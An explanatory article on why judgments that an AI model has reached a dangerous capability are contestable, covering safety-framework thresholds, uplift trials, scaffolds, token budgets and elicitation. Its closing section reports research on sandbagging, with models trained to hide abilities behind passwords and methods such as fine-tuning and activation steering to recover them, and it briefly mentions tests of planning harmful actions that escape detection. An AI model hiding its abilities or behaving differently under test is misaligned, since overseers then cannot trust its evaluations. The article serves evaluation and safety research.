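# Why judgments that an AI system has reached a dangerous capability are contestable

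## What does it mean to say that an AI system has reached a dangerous capability?

A dangerous capability is an ability that would let an AI model contribute to severe harm, either because someone misuses the model or because the model acts harmfully without anyone directing it to. Developers watch three of these abilities most closely: helping a person make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out serious cyberattacks, and automating AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

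A developer that announces its model has reached a dangerous capability means that the model has crossed a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which the developer judges the model able to contribute to severe harm. Developers set these thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, published policies that also state what happens when a model reaches one ("frontier" models are the most capable of their day). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such a policy. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds. Lawmakers have since adopted the approach. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and explain in it how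 they define and assess their thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to set measurable risk tiers defined by model capabilities.

A threshold has an effect only through a capability trigger, a rule that requires some action once the developer judges that a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels: High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI may not release a High model until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards while it is still in development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be good enough. Some triggers are less binding. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will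 do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

The alternative to a capability trigger is to wait until a model misbehaves, or someone does harm with it, and tighten the rules then. An incident is much harder to argue away than a test score, but for harms of this size the first incident may be the catastrophe. OpenAI notes in a footnote to its framework that past deployments are informative about existing risks, but new risks may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. Misbehavior and dangerous capability also don't always occur together, because a weak model can misbehave and a very capable one can behave well for as long as anyone is watching. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI received warnings of both kinds within weeks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists them as separate developments: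 a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, which came out of a model evaluation, and preliminary evidence that Astra, a then unreleased OpenAI model, might have Critical cybersecurity capability.

### How developers word their thresholds

The table lists some current thresholds from the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Google's framework covers Google DeepMind's models and calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025 and may change. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's labels for its two weapons thresholds.

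| Developer | Threshold | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Non-novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | "Significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then use, weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic | Novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | "Significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to do so with weapons whose damage could go far beyond that of COVID-19 |
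| OpenAI | High, biological and chemical | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI | Critical, cybersecurity | Find unknown flaws and build working exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear uplift, level 1 | Give "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI |
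| Meta | High | "Substantially contribute", once deployed, to a scenario that leads to a catastrophic outcome |
| Meta | Critical | "Uniquely enable" such a scenario once deployed, where Meta cannot mitigate the risk, or "substantially contribute" to one through continued development |

Some of these phrases describe things that a tester can observe, such as whether a model found an unknown flaw in a particular program without help. Most of them instead use words like "significantly", "meaningful" and "substantially", which describe a degree but give no unit for measuring it. Two testers can therefore agree on every score and still disagree about whether the model has reached the threshold.

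"Counterfactual" refers to what the field calls uplift, which is how much better someone does at a harmful task with the model than with the other means available. The answer depends on which other means one allows. OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. Both baselines become more outdated every year, so a model can show large uplift against them while adding almost nothing to what an attacker could already get from a rival's product. Both companies can take rival models into account later, when they decide how strong the safeguards must be. "Expected harm" is even harder to test, since it combines the likelihood of attacks with the damage they would do. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

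Small changes of wording can greatly change which models meet a threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes Meta's previous framework, which defined the company's thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. The general definition now depends on whether the model would "substantially contribute" to one. A model that halves the time attackers need for a job they could have finished anyway does not meet the old definition but may well meet the new one.

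One remedy is to define the threshold as a number. In the same survey, METR identified xAI and the coding company Magic as relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most other developers. How useful a number is depends on what it measures. A cap on the share of forbidden requests that a model answers is easy to check, but it measures the model's behavior after training to refuse, and a model that refuses every request may still be capable of fulfilling them. OpenAI instead tests capability on a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a determined attacker may find a way past the refusals. Other numbers measure something closer to ability but are hard to connect to any particular danger. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist suggested shared limits based partly on how well a model predicts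 text, and acknowledged that this figure does not map directly onto tasks.

### From a test score to a danger

Dangerous capability evaluations come in four main kinds. In question sets, evaluators give a model written problems, such as how to rescue a failed laboratory procedure, and score its answers against a key. In agent tasks, they give the model tools and a goal, such as breaking into a practice network, and record how far it gets. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge its quality. Uplift trials compare people who have access to the model with people who don't on a task that stands in for the harmful one. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that its framework covers and keeps slower work, such as red-teaming and laboratory studies, for cases that need more evidence.

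Developers have to infer a model's danger from tests, because they can't safely let a novice build a weapon to see whether it works. The inference has four steps, each depending on the one before: the model's performance in a test, its capability, the uplift it gives to a real actor or system, and the danger in the world. A hypothetical model, Larch, can illustrate each step.

**Performance.** Larch's developer gives it 200 written questions on laboratory troubleshooting, and Larch gets 156 right, or 78%. Human experts averaged 60%. The developer had decided beforehand to treat any score over 70% as a warning, which is what OpenAI calls an "indicative threshold". Even this result can be disputed. Chance alone makes a score from 200 questions uncertain by about six points either way. The answer key may also contain mistakes, some of the questions may have been in Larch's training data, and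 the scoring program may have marked refusals as wrong answers.

The developer wants to know what Larch is capable of, but 78% is only what it scored on one occasion with one set of instructions and tools. More elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to show its best performance, might have produced 90%. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a "lower bound" on what may emerge in real use. Google observes that other people may put much more effort into eliciting a model's abilities than a developer puts into assessing the risk. A model may also perform differently when it is being tested, a possibility OpenAI lists as a subject for research. On the other hand, a critic could argue that the score overstates Larch's capability, because answering short questions is a narrower skill than guiding somebody through weeks of failed experiments, and Larch may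 be good only at answering questions.

**Uplift.** Suppose the developer then recruits 40 novices to attempt a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles part of the dangerous one. Twenty work with Larch and twenty with ordinary internet search. Six of the Larch group finish, compared with three of the others, which is twice as many and a gain of 15 percentage points. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 10 points worse to 40 points better, so the result is compatible with Larch giving no help or a great deal. One side can say that the trial failed to show uplift, and the other that it failed to exclude a doubling. They can also argue about whether a motivated attacker would try harder than a paid volunteer, and whether a harmless procedure is a good substitute for a harmful one.

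Even if Larch doubles a novice's chances of success in the lab, the danger depends on how many people would try, whether they could get the materials, whether Larch's safeguards or the police would stop them, and how well public health services would cope with an attack. Meta says the pathway to a catastrophic outcome is often extremely complex and involves many elements outside the model. The test data include almost no information about these factors. That information comes from experts on terrorism and public health, who disagree about it.

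Mistakes early in this chain tend to understate the danger a model poses, while later mistakes tend to overstate it. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. Treating a high score as direct evidence of danger can make the model look more threatening than it is, because the score doesn't measure everything else an attacker needs.

The thresholds in the table also fall at different points along the chain, and some are much harder to establish than others. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity describes what a model can do, so good agent tasks provide most of the evidence a tester needs. Its High level for biology describes how much a model helps a novice compared with a baseline. Establishing that takes an uplift trial or an educated guess at the result of one. Google's level for weapons describes expected harm, so claiming that a model has reached it requires a view about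 attackers and defenses in the real world.

### Ruling a capability in or out

A rule-out is a finding that a model is clearly below a threshold, and a rule-in is a finding that it has clearly reached one. Rule-outs used to be easy. If Larch had scored no better than guesswork on the 200 questions, its developer could have ruled out the capability without further tests, since a model that cannot answer basic questions is unlikely to guide anyone through the hard parts. As late as April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy, even without safeguards. A rule-in requires much stronger evidence, such as a trial in which novices with the model regularly complete the whole stand-in procedure and novices without it never do. Larch's actual results support neither finding, and as models improve, more of them produce results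 like this.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability. Twenty-five days later, on September 1, after more evidence and further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* judged that the model did meet the threshold.

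When a developer can neither confirm nor rule out that a model has reached a threshold, what it does depends on where its framework puts the burden of proof. Under a precautionary trigger, the developer applies the threshold's safeguards because it can't rule out the capability, without waiting for confirmation. Google defines one of its lower thresholds this way. A model reaches it when, given the model's situational awareness and ability to get around basic oversight, Google "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. Google also sets alert thresholds for its Critical Capability Levels, to give warning before a model reaches them.

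Wherever the threshold is set, a judgment about whether a model has reached it can be wrong in two ways. It can miss a danger, so that a model that has reached the threshold is released without the safeguards, or it can raise a false alarm, so that a model that has not reached the threshold gets them anyway. A missed danger could lead to the severe harm that the framework exists to prevent. The effects of a false alarm are easier to measure and reach the developer immediately, through delayed releases, legitimate users who cannot get help with their work, and additional computing. Constantin put the overhead of the monitoring that OpenAI was introducing in August 2026 at about 20%.

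OpenAI wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall". Precision is the share of flagged models that are dangerous, and recall is the share of dangerous models that are flagged. If four out of ten models are dangerous, a low cut-off that flags seven models, including all four dangerous ones, has a recall of 100% and a precision of 4/7, or about 57%. A high cut-off that flags only two models, both dangerous, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. With the same test, moving the cut-off to reduce either false alarms or missed dangerous models usually increases the other.

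Nobody can calculate either figure for the real thresholds, because that would require a set of models already known to be dangerous. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm is "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it in the way described with older tools, so there are no past cases to check the tests against. A developer that claims high recall is relying on its threat model, which is based on expert opinion about how an attack would go.

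## How much do prompts, tools and computing budget change what a test shows?

A test score depends on both the model and how the tester runs the test. The tester writes the instructions, chooses the tools, and decides how much of its earlier work the model can see and when the test stops. Changing these conditions can move the same model's score by dozens of percentage points, or not at all. Anyone who doubts a reassuringly low score will therefore start by asking how the tester ran the test.

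### How a scaffold works

On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. To let it act, testers place it in a scaffold, also called a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. A common and very simple scaffold, ReAct, runs a loop. It sends the model the task and a list of tools, such as a command line. The model replies with a command, and the scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the record of the work so far, and sends the record back. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or uses up its token budget, the amount of text it may read and produce on the task. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model processes.)

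Each part of the scaffold can turn a failure into a success. A model that can run its program can see error messages and fix its mistakes, while a model without tools has to write a working program on the first attempt. Scaffolds also manage memory, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once and the record of a long task outgrows that limit. Some scaffolds then delete the oldest entries, so the model may lose a password it found an hour earlier. Others use compaction, where the model replaces older entries with a summary. Retries give the model another chance after a wrong answer. A scaffold can also divide the work among copies of the model. In METR's Triframe, one copy advises on strategy, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated one.

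Memory made a very large difference to scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) investigated why the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model had scored only 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which condenses older context instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

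OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, found an even larger gap when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% on the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% on a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for preserving reasoning and compacting the record. Those two runs used different levels of reasoning effort. With the effort set to "high" in both, the scores were 54.8% and 99.9%. The improvement didn't come from spending more, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run cost about $26,000.

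ARC Prize will keep publishing both scores because they measure different things. The standard harness shows how models compare under identical, minimal conditions, and the other shows how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. The second is closer to what a dangerous capability evaluation needs, since an attacker would use those features too. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other exaggerates progress. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra's score on that harness is 62.7%.

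### Do scaffolds usually matter this much?

Other comparisons have produced both large and negligible effects. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The largest gap between scaffolds was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, excluding runs affected by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points. GPT-5.5 varied by no more than 6 points. Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models, and the results contradicted this. However, the ReAct scaffold had different web tools from the other two, which may explain some of the difference.

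METR found that replacing its own simple scaffolds with commercial coding tools had almost no effect on its measurements. Many people had suspected that the simple scaffolds understated what models could do, because companies had put so much work into the commercial tools. For *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. It estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. Neither estimate differed significantly from the one METR had obtained with its own scaffolds. When METR resampled its data many times to gauge the uncertainty, Claude Code beat ReAct, one of METR's scaffolds, in 50.7% of the samples. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) likewise found that for open-weight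 models (those whose files anyone can download), the choice of scaffold affected the cost of solving software problems more than the accuracy.

One possible explanation for most of these results is that a scaffold matters when it withholds something the task requires. ReAct, Claude Code and Codex all let a model run code and see the result, so exchanging one for another changes little. The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness withheld the model's own reasoning in games that reward learning from one move to the next. But testers can't easily know in advance what a task will require. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly models ranked under different scaffolds, on a scale where higher means closer agreement, and found values from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another. It also found that a new scaffold can change which tasks a model solves while leaving the average score about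 the same. A new scaffold may therefore give a model a dangerous capability, by letting it solve the one task an attacker needs, without raising its average score.

Some apparent scaffold effects are due to chance. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved one model's score by 27 points, which was only 4 of 15 tasks. Chance variation on the same test was about half as large.

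More generous conditions can also produce a score that is too high. While preparing their benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied published solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. A tester who gives a model internet access to bring out its best performance may therefore be measuring how well it finds published answers.

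### Does the wording of the prompt matter?

Rewording a prompt usually has a smaller effect, unless it removes information the model needs. *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on PhD-level questions, varying only the prompt. Removing the instructions on how to format the answer lowered their scores by 9 and 12 percentage points. Changes of tone, such as "I order", affected scores on individual questions, but the effects mostly cancelled out in the average. However, *Mind Your Tone* (2025), a short study, found that rude prompts produced better scores on multiple-choice questions than polite ones. In *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which tested how well models imitate participants in experiments, paraphrasing the prompt shifted scores by at most 8.8 points, while changing the agent's design shifted them by more than 32.

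A model can score well or get zero depending only on whether its answers follow the required format. *Augur* (2026) had three models choose among five permitted actions in 11 test cases. One of them scored 73% with the prompt it had been trained on and 0% with a general one, because it answered with actions that weren't on the list. The zero was due to a formatting failure and was not a measure of the model's judgment. Reading the model's answers will expose such a mistake, which a tester may miss by looking only at the scores.

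All four studies used harmless tasks, and GPT-4o is an old model. On dangerous tasks, the prompt's wording can also determine whether the model refuses, which is one reason OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses. Testers can go further and train a model to bring out more of its abilities, but that changes the model itself.

### What happens when the budget grows

The most systematic evidence on computing budgets comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) studied 12 models on seven benchmarks. The main experiment covered six of the models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks. Every model used the same ReAct scaffold, with compaction, and made ten attempts at each task, submitting up to 999 answers per attempt.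 In five attempts, the model was told whether each answer was right, and in the other five it was told only that its answer had been saved.

The table shows how much the models gained when the budget rose from the top of the range typical of published tests to this study's limit.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
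| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two largest gains are uncertain. The FrontierMath gain is 11.7 plus or minus 11.0 points and rests on only twelve problems. The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are small because typical budgets were already large. The effect is substantial when the starting budget is lower. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%.

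On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models levelled off within the usual budget of just 16,000 tokens, and raising it more than 600-fold made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an attack, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. If so, small budgets distort cyber tests more than tests of written advice. But McFadyen and colleagues caution that the plateau could also come from their scaffold or the model that graded the answers.

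Cyber tasks showed some of the steadiest gains from larger token budgets. AISI gave ten models 71 tasks that each required breaking into a system or cracking a code to retrieve a hidden piece of text. All ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier AISI analysis with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold.

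Testers often don't report the computing budget, so readers can't correct for a small one. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 published descriptions of how testers had run these benchmarks, and 42 of them gave no token limit.

### Why fixed budgets cut off the longest tasks first

The longer a task would take a skilled person, the more tokens a model needs to complete it. AISI compared human working time with the fewest tokens any model had needed to succeed on each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks. Tasks that took people ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens (a power law with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0), although individual tasks varied a lot.

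Suppose that Larch, the hypothetical model from the previous section, needs a million tokens for each hour a task would take a human. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, it can't finish a task longer than two and a half hours, however skilled it is, so the tester records every longer task as a failure. A budget of 50 million tokens moves the cut-off to 50 hours, and a failure on a task shorter than that is much more likely to reflect a real limit on what Larch can do.

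AISI estimated the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five, on its set of cyber tasks. For the leading models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours, or nearly two working days, when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Someone who saw only the first estimate would greatly underestimate what these models could do with more tokens.

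A larger budget also made progress look faster. Using 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had previously estimated that time horizons on its cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the fitted trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. With a 60% steeper trend, the high-budget estimate triples in the time the low-budget estimate takes to double. A developer that uses low-budget tests to forecast when its models will reach a threshold will therefore predict a date that is too late.

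The trend is steeper because newer models make better use of extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved harder tasks more consistently, while savings in tokens were less regular. Older models often got stuck, so running a test for longer mostly just cost more money. A budget that was adequate for last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's, even if the test setup stays the same.

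It is less clear how far this applies outside cybersecurity. When METR gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens per task instead of 8 million, its time horizon barely changed. In AISI's own data, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks. Testers can plot the score against the budget. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the score is a lower bound. A flat curve is more reassuring, but only for the scaffold that the tester used.

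### What repeated attempts add

An attacker who fails can try again. If a model has probability *p* of succeeding at a task in one attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

because (1 − *p*)^*k* is the probability that every attempt fails. With *p* = 5%, a single attempt nearly always fails. Twenty attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give more than 99%.

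This works only if the attempts are independent. A benchmark score of 5% can mean that the model has a 5% chance on every task, or that it always solves the same one task in twenty and never solves the others. In the second case, a hundred attempts at each task still produce a score of 5%. Real models fall in between, since they tend to repeat the same mistake on a given task. The tester can only tell these cases apart by running each task many times. AISI usually made five attempts under each set of conditions, which is too few to catch rare successes, because a model with a true success rate of 5% on a task fails all five attempts 77% of the time.

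The attacker must also be able to recognize a success. That is easy for someone trying to break into a computer, because the break-in either works or doesn't. Someone with a hundred laboratory protocols, only one of them correct, has to use time and materials testing them to find it. In AISI's data on Humanity's Last Exam, submitting further answers added 25 points to the success rate when the model learned whether each answer was right, but only 9 points when it did not. Even 9 points is too high an estimate for someone who can't tell which answer is right, because the researchers gave credit if any submitted answer was correct. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

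Whether a model does better with one long attempt or several shorter ones, given the same total number of tokens, depends on the test and the model. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the tokens for one long attempt among ten separate attempts, average success on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newest models did worse because each attempt ended before they had made enough progress. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do therefore has to try both.

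### Whose budget should count?

Since the score depends on the budget, someone has to decide how much spending a test should represent. A typical user might pay for a few attempts, a criminal group for thousands, and a state for as many as it thinks useful. The thresholds quoted in the previous section offer some guidance, because several name an actor, such as a novice or a "low to medium resourced" group, but none gives a sum of money. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve of scores against spending, since its upper end shows what well-funded attackers could achieve and its lower end shows what everyone else could.

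One objection is that very large budgets are unrealistic. With enough tokens and attempts, a model may eventually do almost anything that a computer can check, and a result that costs more than hiring an expert shows little added danger. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, helps make this objection precise by separating two reasons why a model might use more computing. The model may be doing a bigger job, which a person would also charge more to do, or it may be spending more relative to what a person would charge for the same job. Only the second eventually makes the model more expensive than hiring a person.

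By that standard, the budgets in AISI's cyber tests were modest. At the limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt and less than $60 for the most expensive. A hundred average attempts would cost about $1,000, which an individual or a criminal group could afford. AISI also cites a software test in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild a program that would have taken an engineer weeks. At the price per token of AISI's most expensive attempt, that would cost about $1,200, still much less than several weeks of an engineer's pay. Wages may even be too low a limit on what an attacker would spend, because a criminal who can't find a willing expert may pay more for a model than the expert would have charged.

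A state could spend thousands of times more, but it would get less for each dollar. If every doubling of the budget adds the same number of percentage points, as in AISI's cyber tests, then spending a thousand times as much adds only about ten times that number. Nobody knows whether the pattern continues that far. States can also hire their own experts, so a system with a given score may give them less uplift than it would give a small group.

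The objection weakens further over time, because the price of tokens falls. AISI points out that capabilities that are prohibitively expensive today may become cheap later, without any change to the model. A criminal group could eventually afford a computing budget that only a state would pay for when the model was released, and the model may still be in use by then. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can repeat the tests at larger budgets and add safeguards as prices fall. But a developer that has published the model's weights, the files needed to run it, can't take back the copies people have already downloaded.

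## Can a model have abilities that its testers fail to bring out?

Testers can give a model good tools and a generous budget and still miss an ability it has. A success is therefore much stronger evidence that a model has an ability than a failure is that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a practice network, testers can conclude that it is able to, unless the answer had leaked or the scoring was wrong. If it fails, they know only that it failed with their instructions, their tools and their version of the model.

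A model's latent capability is what it could do under the best elicitation. The elicitation gap is the difference between that and the performance the testers obtained. The hypothetical model Larch scored 78% on its laboratory questions. If it could have scored 90% with the best elicitation, the gap is 12 percentage points.

"The best elicitation" needs a limit, because with enough help almost any model could appear to do almost anything. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as having a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask a model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. One successful prompt is then enough to prove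 that a model has a capability, but proving that it lacks one would require ruling out every reasonable prompt, and testers can't try them all. The definition also leaves out abilities that appear only after further training. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can do that training, and so may be able to bring out more abilities than the definition counts.

### Refusals, further training and later discoveries

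The most common reason a model scores below its ability is that it refuses to answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes three tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons on which scores fell during training because later versions refused more often. A "helpful-only" version, which was not trained to refuse, answered the same questions and scored highly. Anthropic tested several versions saved during training and based its assessment on the highest score any of them achieved.

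*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) warns that training a model not to refuse may remove only its open refusals, leaving a model that attempts every task but does some of them worse than it could. Similarly, Greenblatt and colleagues cite a growing body of work in which methods meant to delete dangerous knowledge from a model only hid it, and people could often recover it by getting around the model's safety training.

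A little further training can also reveal abilities in a model that isn't hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) an ordinary model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on a single worked answer from a reasoning test, which raised its score on that test by 10 percentage points. Fine-tuning on a single worked answer from a coding test raised the reasoning score by the same amount. One coding problem is unlikely to have taught the model much about the reasoning questions, so it presumably changed how the model used abilities it already had.

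Other improvements come from people finding better ways to use a model whose weights haven't changed. Testers may see signs before release that such improvements are possible. On one of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, Opus 4.6 scored more than twice as high with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. On another test, of how well a model can plan rare harmful actions that escape detection, Anthropic judged that it had clearly failed to bring out the model's full ability. It had little confidence in the result and no other test of that ability ready.

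### Experiments that hide an ability on purpose

Nobody can measure the elicitation gap of an ordinary model directly, because nobody knows its latent capability. Researchers instead train a model to hide an ability they know it has, then check how much of that ability various methods recover. Suppose a model scores 20% while hiding the ability and 80% otherwise. A method that raises its score to 74% has recovered 90% of the gap.

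In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues created such models by fine-tuning capable ones to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to restore full performance without the password on tasks that included coding, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Where the answers were long, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, possibly because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from. Fine-tuning on one subject often restored performance in others too, even when each had its own password.

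Recovery was much less reliable without good examples. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but often remained far below its hidden ability. Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the correct ones, often worked for code. But on mathematics problems, a model imitating a very weak one rarely found a correct answer, so there was little to reward.

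In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared methods for bringing out hidden abilities in password-locked models and in "circuit-broken" ones, whose internal processing also changes when the password is missing. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover these abilities, although only fine-tuning worked for writing code, and activation steering, which alters a model's internal state while it runs, failed.

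Le and colleagues then showed that a different form of steering could work. A model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded the activations when a model answered honestly and when it underperformed, and used the difference between the averages to find the direction that separates the two states. Earlier steering had pushed the activations some distance in such a direction. Le and colleagues set them to the honest position, using the formula

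*h* → *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *tv*

where *h* is the activations, *v* is the direction (with length 1) and *t* is the honest position along it. The middle term removes the model's current position along that direction, and the last term inserts the honest one. The exact position matters because the lock works like a switch. In one small model, the locked state was at −28 and the unlocked state at +68. Accuracy stayed low until the activations had moved about 60% of the way between them, and then it rose sharply. A push that stopped halfway would have achieved almost nothing.

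On multiple-choice questions, this method recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap in eleven password-locked models. (A figure over 100% means that the model did slightly better than it had with the password.) Le and colleagues also tried the method on three of the models Hofstätter and colleagues had published, and recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. The weights of those models had not changed since 2025, so a tester who relied on steering then would have missed abilities that a better version of steering revealed a year later.

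The method recovered nothing from circuit-broken models, whose later processing undid the change. It also needs a record of the model answering honestly, which testers who suspect a real model of hiding abilities may not have. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that an evaluator who knows the password doesn't need an elicitation method. Its approach begins the model's answer for it, which restores part of the hidden ability, and uses the resulting activations to approximate the honest state.

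### When testers don't know whether anything is hidden

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew that the model was hiding something. Taylor and colleagues, who work at AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, withheld that knowledge from the testers. One team prepared five models, of which two hid abilities and three hid nothing but had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A second team had 160 person-hours to find out which was which, without training the models. It identified one of the two underperformers, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three models that hid nothing. One of those three was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that the first team had padded to look larger. The testers expected a model that size to perform better and found its ordinary mistakes suspicious. New prompts didn't help, since they often raised the other models' scores by as much as those of the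 underperformers.

The testers recovered more of the models' abilities once they could train them. Fine-tuning on one correct answer fully restored the performance of the underperformer they had missed. They ran out of time to try this on tasks that require tools, where the other underperformer fell short, but later analysis showed that it would have worked there too. The example had to come from the same test, because a model that underperformed only on certain tasks could keep underperforming on them after training on others.

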